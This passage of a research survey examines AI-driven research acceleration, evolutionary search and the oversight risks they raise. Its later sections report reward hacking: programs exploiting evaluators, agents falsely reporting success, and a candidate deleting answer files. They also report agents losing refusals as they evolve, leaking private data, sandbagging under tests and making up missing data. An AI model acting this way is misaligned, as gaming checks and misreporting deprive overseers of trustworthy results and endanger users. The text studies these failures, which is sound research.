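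The range is too wide for a useful forecast. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one year, the thousandfold gain would take less than four years at a ratio of 3.6 and about 590 years at a ratio of 0.4.

More data of the same kind may not narrow the range much. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of people or papers in a field, but the compute available for experiments was also growing quickly. If growth in compute produced some of the progress, an estimate that counts only people overstates λ/β. The data also come from human-led research, and the exponents could differ for AI researchers who share everything they learn.

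A more direct approach is to check whether capabilities are already improving faster. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four measures. The best fit used two straight trends, one for ordinary language models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This would mean the faster pace came from a single change of method. But several curves with continuing acceleration fitted individual measures about as well, so it isn't clear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

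### The dispute over compute

Research requires labour and compute, and AI can multiply the labour much faster than factories can build chips. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding therefore shifts the constraint to hardware. A team can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for cluster time to test the idea.

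In the growth model, suppose labour accounts for two-thirds of the exponent on effort and compute for one-third. If the supply of chips stays fixed, only labour rises with A, and λ effectively falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A then takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of about 7% less time.

The bottleneck is more severe if labour can't replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When it is high, more of one input easily makes up for a lack of the other. When it is near zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. A standard formula with equal weights on labour L and compute K is

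E = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If compute stays fixed, adding labour can raise E at most twofold when σ is 0.5 and at most sixteenfold when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1 or more, adding labour can raise E without limit.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from about a decade of data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic model put it at about 2.6, which means labour can largely replace compute. When they accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero. The result therefore depends on whether results from small experiments reliably hold for large models.

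Davidson argues that the bottleneck is weaker than it looks. As the largest models grew, laboratories could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving. Researchers can also choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and reduce the computation each one needs. However, optimisers such as Lion have lost some of their advantage in large training runs, so results from small experiments can be misleading.

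The newest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These findings count against the view that compute already limits the rate of progress. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, so its experience doesn't show how much extra labour could speed up progress with a fixed supply. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

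### Why evolutionary search is especially exposed

A researcher can reject many ideas by thinking about them, but evolutionary search has to run every candidate to score it. A shortage of compute therefore directly limits how many candidates the search can test.

Suppose a language model takes five minutes to write a new candidate, and the evaluator takes 55 minutes to test it. A model that wrote candidates instantly would make each cycle only 9% faster.

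The compute a search needs also rises steeply with the size of the model being trained. In the search over pre-training recipes in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, the baseline took about 36 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, 800 candidates would need roughly 3,800 GPU-hours. The same search on a model that needs a thousand times as much compute would take about 3.8 million GPU-hours.

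Better AI can reduce the compute a search needs by proposing better candidates, which is partly why AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch. More efficient training also reduces the compute needed for each test. If an evolved recipe halves the compute needed for training, the same chips can test twice as many candidates, so the search has helped to speed itself up. The gain disappears if the laboratory uses the saved compute to train larger models and has to test candidates at the new size.

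The benefit of the extra tests depends on how the search uses them. Raising the number of candidates in one round from 100 to 200 increases the winner's expected lead over the average by only about a tenth. If every round worked this way, doubling compute would raise the rate of progress by about a tenth (a λ of about 0.13). Running twice as many rounds in the same time could nearly double the rate, but only if each test finishes sooner. Extra chips don't guarantee that, since many training runs can't use them efficiently.

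These figures apply to searches that learn only from scores. A language model that reads the logs of failed candidates gets more information from each test, and nobody has measured λ for such a search.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report Google DeepMind published for its new model in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It reported that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

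A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This definition is much easier to meet than one that requires the rate of progress to keep rising.

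The two statements can both be true. In the growth model, progress stays steady when rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. AI could be supplying a large share of that effort and keeping progress from slowing, even though the index shows no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to gains made after the October report. He gave no measurement, so his statement is weak evidence of a change in pace.

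In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. The estimate measures who led the work, and how much this speeds up research depends on how long each piece of work takes. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as a person would, the gain would come from what people did with the time they saved.

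Extrapolating such a share is risky. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the work could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The first tasks that AI takes over are probably the easiest to automate, so the rest could take longer. Even if the projection is right about who does the work, the rate of progress would still depend on λ, β and compute.

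The amount of code written is another imperfect measure. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled what this implies for research speed. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the other work then limits the speed of research. A smaller coding speed-up could produce the same output if extra code were very valuable, for instance because researchers could test more ideas. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

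Staff surveys may be even less reliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a figure from one such survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering. In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

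The most careful public estimate of a laboratory's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results:

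| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

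Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Even so, one doubling of the pace doesn't show that another will follow. The size of the speed-up also depends on the scale of the index.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In August, it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers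 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

These results still leave λ highly uncertain. O'Shei mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that researchers' productivity rose twelvefold. If effort really rose twelvefold and the pace doubled, with nothing else changing, λ would be about 0.28. If effort actually rose threefold, λ would be about 0.63. With β at 0.5, progress would slow if λ were 0.28 and accelerate if it were 0.63.

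These measurements include everything AI does in a laboratory, such as writing ordinary code, finding bugs and preparing data, so they don't isolate the effect of evolutionary search. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time is one of the few published figures for how much time an evolutionary search saved in training a frontier model.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that any form of self-improvement could sustain acceleration for long. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence because it requires such extreme growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Fast growth has often levelled off in the past.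 A model from 1960 predicted an infinite human population by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because the remaining ideas are still the harder ones to find. He argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement.

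The growth model already includes this decline, and Thorstad acknowledges that some other models do too. Acceleration needs λ to exceed β, which can happen even when β is well above zero. In semiconductors, his own example, λ is about 5 times β. The decline compounds over many cycles, but so does the growth in effort when AI does the research. Thorstad's argument is stronger if β rises as a field matures, because a ratio measured today would overstate the ratio in later cycles.

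He also expects bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole process at most ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and one slow step can delay everything that depends on it. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research at the old pace into a year.

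Thorstad points out that the best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Such limits will eventually slow any growth in hardware. They are weaker evidence that software progress will slow, because nobody knows how far current methods are from the best possible ones.

His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in compute brought roughly linear gains in performance.

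These comparisons depend on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks advocates of rapid growth to name a measure that rises exponentially and to explain why its rise would give AI great power. The odds of winning at chess rise exponentially, but their rise doesn't show why AI would gain such power.

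Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument for sustained growth. Chalmers suggests that a small increase in the ability to design AI could produce a large increase in the ability of the resulting system, and as an example compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The same objection applies to METR's finding, which covers about a year at one company.

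Bostrom calculates the rate of progress in AI by dividing the design effort applied to it by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. This is close to the growth model, where E^λ represents the effort and A^β the difficulty. Bostrom gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as training on larger collections of text. Thorstad finds several of these reasons plausible but thinks they support only a limited period of rapid gains.

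He allows that declining research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore make growth over many orders of magnitude less likely, but they don't rule out several fast doublings. The empirical literature doesn't rule them out either, though it offers little direct support. Wen's review of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (September 2026), concluded that some systems had improved how they produce later updates, but that no study had shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

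### What a bound would require

If the first doubling of A takes time T and λ − β has a constant value d other than zero, D doublings take

T × (1 − 2^(−dD)) / (1 − 2^(−d)).

A limit on the speed of progress therefore needs a lower limit on T and an upper limit on d; best estimates aren't enough. If d is 0.1, ten doublings take 7.5 times as long as the first one. But if the evidence shows only that d is at most 0.4, the guaranteed minimum is 3.9 times as long. An upper limit on D, the number of doublings still possible, would also limit how far progress could go.

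To put an upper limit on d, researchers would need to know how λ and β change as AI improves, how closely research effort follows A, and how far labour can replace compute. They would also need a forecast of chip supply. T has to come from a measure of A that reflects useful work and that people outside the laboratory can check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the least-studied area of the field.

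Bounding the speed-up from evolutionary search alone would require further figures: the compute needed to test a candidate at the size where the result matters, the average gain per test compared with random sampling, and the share of that gain that remains in a full training run. It would also require knowing how fast language models are reducing the number of tests needed, and how far that number can fall.

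## What selection by score does to behaviour that is not scored

Evolutionary search chooses parents by their score alone. If a fault in the evaluator awards points for the wrong thing, a candidate that collects those points counts as an improvement. The search then uses it as a parent, and its children inherit the behaviour that earned the points. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it should measure.

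Larger searches are more likely to find rare faults in the scoring. If one mutation in a thousand exploits such a fault, a search that tests 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding such a mutation, and a search that tests 5,000 has about a 99% chance. The mutation then spreads as fast as a real improvement would.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single candidate of this kind can make the rest of a search meaningless. In their system, a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluator, and any candidate it flags cannot become a parent.

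Sometimes the hacks outscore every genuine solution. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task on which genuine programs scored at most about 0.01. Programs that located the evaluator's functions and used them to try out answers typically scored above 0.015. After the search, the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015, which would also have removed any genuine program that scored that high.

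### Cases from digital evolution

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Many of the accounts involve a faulty score. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution often finds a loophole more easily than the solution the researchers wanted.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over, without any working limbs. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring its speed.

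GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving its code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. With those files missing, the scoring code gave every candidate a perfect score.

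The third case involves a test meant to filter out unwanted behaviour. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

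Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. None of these programs could plan or deceive. The test removed only those fast copiers that copied quickly while being tested, so the others survived.

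Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. But they say a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

### Searches that use language models

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, that hacks remain a problem when a language model proposes the mutations, and that the problem can get worse. One might expect fewer hacks, because the model has seen enough human writing to tell that the user did not want an empty list.

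One of their cases is a MAP-Elites search for varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. These labels determined the puzzle's cell in the archive. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills the code did not use. The second model copied the lists into its labels, and the archive filled with puzzles that looked diverse. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before labelling.

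In another project, a search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely also found prompts that made the evaluator mislabel safe responses as unsafe. An evaluator that compared responses with one another was harder to fool than one that scored them separately. These cases show that language models can introduce new kinds of hacks, but nobody has measured whether they make hacking more common overall.

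The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced variants that falsely reported success. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the functions that checked them, though hiding those functions did not eliminate it. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by one of the groups behind the project, adds that the record of every code change made the hacks easy to catch, but preventing them needs more work.

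### Less reward hacking in AIDE²

In AIDE², which evolves AI research agents, reward hacking became less common even though the search never measured it directly. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a graphics processor. None of the tasks that guided the search involved writing kernels.

Each agent tried to make kernels faster and saw only how fast the kernels ran on their own. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three kinds of model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. For example, a kernel that ran three times as fast alone but only 1.2 times as fast in training would count. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and model and averaged the results over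 three attempts.

| Agent | Share of cases with reward hacking | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 55% | 21 |
| Step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% | 15 |

If the cases were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance.

The way AIDE² selects agents may partly explain the fall. It grades them on private data, so an agent gains nothing by exploiting quirks of the public score. Selection therefore penalised something close to reward hacking, and the resulting habits may have carried over to kernels.

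In the final agent, every prompt for writing code also includes a new reminder that private data will determine the score and that the language model should prefer solutions that generalise. This reminder could account for much of the change, but Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites were responsible. To find out, they would have to remove the rewrites one at a time and repeat the kernel test each time.

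The measure is limited because it includes kernels that were written honestly but worked less well in a real model than in isolation, and it excludes kernels that gained almost no speed in isolation. An agent that was worse at speeding up kernels could therefore have a lower rate without being any more honest.

### Safety drift in self-evolving agents

Selection makes an unscored behaviour more common if it goes with higher scores and less common if it goes with lower ones. In AIDE², avoiding hacks probably went with better grades. But many safety precautions take time or prevent an agent from finishing a task, which can lower its score. Suppose half the agents in a population ask for confirmation before deleting files, and asking lowers their success rate from 55% to 50%. If the search chooses parents in proportion to their scores and nothing else changes, the share that asks falls to about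 28% after ten rounds and below 1% after 50.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this argument in general terms, saying that safety reduces performance and evolution removes whatever reduces performance. It also calculates that if safety compliance fell by 1% per generation, too little for a check on any one generation to catch, about 40% would be lost over 50 generations. This calculation assumes a steady decline, but experiments have found several different patterns.

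*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. The paper's experiment closest to evolutionary search used AFlow, which tries variants of an agent's workflow and builds on those that score well. The researchers ran it for 20 rounds, scoring the variants only on ordinary coding problems. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% afterwards.

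The winning workflow generated three answers and used a final step to choose among them, which looked harmless. That step tended to pick detailed answers. This is useful for ordinary programming, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

Shao and colleagues also tested other ways in which agents change themselves:

- **Memory.** A coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.
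- **Tools.** Agents built on eight language models made tools for one task and could reuse them in a similar but riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. This is a failure rate, so it doesn't show how much the agents changed.
- **Weights.** Models trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set themselves. Their safety scores, measured every ten steps, gradually declined.

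In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that when agents learned from stored experience, harmful requests succeeded much more often after the first few updates. The success rate then levelled off without falling back. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

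Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the final step of the AFlow workflow raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared evolving agents with otherwise identical agents that could not change. Each agent worked as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The evolving agents received feedback on whether they had completed their tasks, but never on safety, and could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched evolution off and gave both kinds of agent new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

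The evolving agents completed 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, which the unchanged agents never did. One agent made a tool that removed private details only on request, so later tasks could expose them by default.

The contrast of 316 to zero is much larger than one would expect in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues started with tests that the unchanged agent passed, then revised them to find cases where only the evolving agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though it still comes from a search for failures.

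A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of its 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the reasoning behind its use looks fine.

Most of these experiments followed one agent as it changed and did not select among many candidates. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody has established how often ordinary selection for performance makes agents less safe. A proper test would use candidates that no attacker had influenced, apply the same safety tests throughout, and record both the candidates the search kept and those it rejected. Researchers could then tell whether selection caused a decline in safety or the decline would have happened anyway.

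### Systems with aims of their own

Reward hacking exploits a faulty score, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a problem that could arise even if the score were right on every test. It distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises for. Training optimises an image classifier for a low error rate, but the classifier generally does not optimise for anything itself. A chess program does, because it compares possible moves and picks those most likely to win.

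Training searches through a huge number of possible systems. Some of them may themselves be optimisers, which compare possible actions and choose the best by some internal objective. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimiser and the training process the base optimiser. Varied tasks could favour mesa-optimisers, because a system that can work out a good action doesn't need a separate rule for every case.

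AutoML-Zero is a harmless, if loose, example of this. Its search produced a program that reduced its own errors once it had to imitate many networks instead of one.

Selection by score depends on a system's behaviour, not its objective. A coding agent that aims to write working software and one that aims to make tests pass may behave identically as long as passing the tests requires working software. They then receive the same score, so selection does not favour the first. If they later become able to edit the tests, they will behave differently, and the second will use all its skill for the wrong purpose. Making a learned system's objective match the intended one is called inner alignment.

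The usual analogy is human evolution, which produced capable planners whose aims differ from the criterion that shaped them. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but few people plan to have as many descendants as possible. People want things such as food, sex and status, which helped their ancestors to reproduce. They use contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, even when they know how evolution works.

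The misevolution experiments are not evidence that AI agents have acquired such aims, because an agent with no objective of its own can cause the same failures by writing an overly broad rule into its instructions and then following it. Ofria's organisms also behaved differently under test without having aims.

### Whether the analogy holds

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI training works. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain's learning process and its basic rewards. People's values then form during their lives, through learning that natural selection cannot directly correct. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights directly after every batch of examples. Developers can also choose the examples, test the model in new situations and train it again if they dislike the result.

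These differences give developers much more control than natural selection exerted, and they weaken any prediction that AI must follow the course of human evolution. But the basic difficulty remains, because gradient descent also corrects only the behaviour that appears in training, and several objectives can produce that behaviour. More tests can rule out some of these objectives, but as Ofria found, a filter can also favour candidates that behave well only while being tested.

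The objection is weaker for some evolutionary searches than for ordinary training, because these searches, like human evolution, select among individuals that also learn. In DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiment, the outer loop evolved the agents' internal rewards, and each agent then learned to pursue them. These rewards stood in for winning, much as hunger stands in for survival. A search over training code could likewise change what a model learns to pursue while selecting only for its final score.

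Harness editing differs from natural selection in other ways. A language model proposes each change for a reason it can state, people can read the resulting code, and the model's weights stay the same. Developers can also prevent changes to some parts of the harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that keeps all its safeguards in code the agent cannot modify, and recommends that people review an evolved harness before using it.

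Reviewing an evolved harness may be difficult. Srikanth and colleagues describe their evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and say some parts may be unused leftovers from earlier steps. Reviewing the harness also can't reveal what aims the language model inside it learned in training. A harness search neither creates nor removes such aims, but it can give a model that has them better tools.

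## The argument that search could let capabilities outrun oversight

Some researchers worry that automated search could make AI systems more capable faster than people can learn to check and control them. The argument has four premises:

1. A search can make AI systems more capable without anyone understanding each step.
2. Nobody can put a firm upper limit on the pace in advance.
3. Oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, test, correct and stop an AI system, improves more slowly than capability can.
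4. A period in which oversight lags behind could do serious or irreversible harm.

If all four premises are true, developers who run such searches are taking a risk of unknown size. But the premises are about what could happen, so the argument doesn't show that oversight will fail.

Jeff Clune made an early version of this argument in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn a system's architecture, learning algorithm and training environments until general AI emerged. The outer loop could use evolution or another method. He thought this might be the fastest route to general AI, and a more dangerous one than designing a system piece by piece.

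### Capability without understanding

Some evolved programs are easy to read, such as AlphaEvolve's short rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres. A reviewer can also read just the changes that led to the final program and skip the other candidates. In the eight-day AIDE² run, that would mean reading seven rewrites out of 99.

Reading a code change isn't always enough to understand its effect, though. The AIDE² researchers had all of the final agent's code and still couldn't tell which parts produced its gains. Changes to a model's weights are much harder to follow, because a single update can alter billions of numbers.

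Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, expect interpretability to be a further problem if a search produces new kinds of network. Interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out how a network produces its outputs, often require manual analysis and suit particular architectures, so a new design might need new methods. The human brain also evolved, and neuroscientists still haven't worked out how it functions.

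Clune points out, against his own concern, that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that making them harder to understand may not matter. This objection weakens the case against evolutionary search in particular, but it supports the premise, because people already build capable systems without understanding them.

Reviewing only the winner's ancestors also leaves out the rejected candidates, which all ran during testing. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could find useful designs without ever running a dangerous one, such as a robot controller that damages the robot. They suggest a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, in which the search must find high-scoring solutions for some cells of the grid but never for others. This is difficult because a search normally learns what a candidate does by running it.

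Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, think developers have a practical reason to keep open-ended systems understandable. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. By this definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can't understand what it produces. They therefore treat solving the safety problems of open-ended systems as part of the minimum specification for a useful one. But a search that selects only by score can keep raising the score after people have stopped understanding its products.

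### A pace without a known ceiling

Published estimates of how research effort turns into progress are compatible with both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration, so nobody can yet put a firm upper limit on the speed-up. This uncertainty isn't evidence that progress will be fast.

Clune worried that capabilities could jump suddenly. Computing power that had achieved little could achieve a great deal once researchers added the last missing component, and they might not realise what they had built until afterwards. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first.

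The pace can also change when the language model inside the search is replaced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test in which Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and they don't measure speed-ups in real training. Still, a forecast based on the 2025 model would have been far too low for this task.

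In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues set out the sceptics' arguments. Models that train only on their own output tend to get worse, computing power may run short, and current systems are poor at choosing which problems to work on. Under the assumptions of one theoretical result, no finite number of internal revisions can move a system into a higher class of computation.

The point about self-training applies only weakly to evolutionary search, because the search gets new information from its evaluator. The theoretical result limits which problems a system could ever solve, but not how quickly it improves at the ones it can solve. Chen and colleagues add that none of these arguments implies a limit on what AI could achieve while people continue to set the direction.

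The evidence on choosing problems is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher's next step had led a session off course and had models suggest a next step instead. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's step in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. People therefore still seem to contribute judgement that the models lack, though the models are improving.

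Individual searches are easier to predict. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran all of the post-training for a 30-billion-weight model without human involvement. It completed four rounds over several weeks and scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. Its operators could estimate how many more rounds would fit into a month, but not how much improvement each would bring.

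### Whether oversight can keep up

If Anthropic's reviewers had kept reading the same amount of code while the company's output rose eightfold, they would now review only an eighth of it. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck.

The company now has Claude check proposed changes as well. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement, but about two-thirds would still have reached users.

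A second reviewer helps most if it misses different faults from the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% get past both. When the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss faults for the same reason it introduced them, and its review then adds little.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging. Keeping test questions private defends well against overfitting, as AIDE² showed, but it doesn't prevent a model from noticing that it is being tested.

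A large search also gives an imperfect safety test many chances to fail. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the test catches 90% of unsafe ones, the test has a 63% chance of missing at least one unsafe candidate in a search that produces 1,000.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints that worked at an earlier stage may stop working as the system changes, so developers have to keep updating them.

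The main argument against the premise is that AI can speed up oversight too. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. AlphaEvolve has also improved the probes that Google uses to read a model's internal activity.

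Both projects had a score that a computer could calculate. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where a reliable checker exists, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and worst where a model has to judge its own work. Much of oversight is hard to check in this way. For example, no test suite can show that a model will behave well in situations nobody has thought of.

Automated overseers may also give misleading reports. One benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss tested seven leading models in situations where the only honest answer was to admit failure, and they did not admit it 34.2% of the time. When data were missing, all seven made some up, though some disclosed it. However, A-Evolve-Training detected partway through its run that its development score was rising without matching improvement on the outside test, and stopped relying on that score.

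Capability can improve faster than oversight wherever computers can score capability but people have to judge oversight. The gap would narrow if researchers found more aspects of safety they could measure reliably, or if laboratories waited for human review before using a new system.

### Whether a lag would do harm

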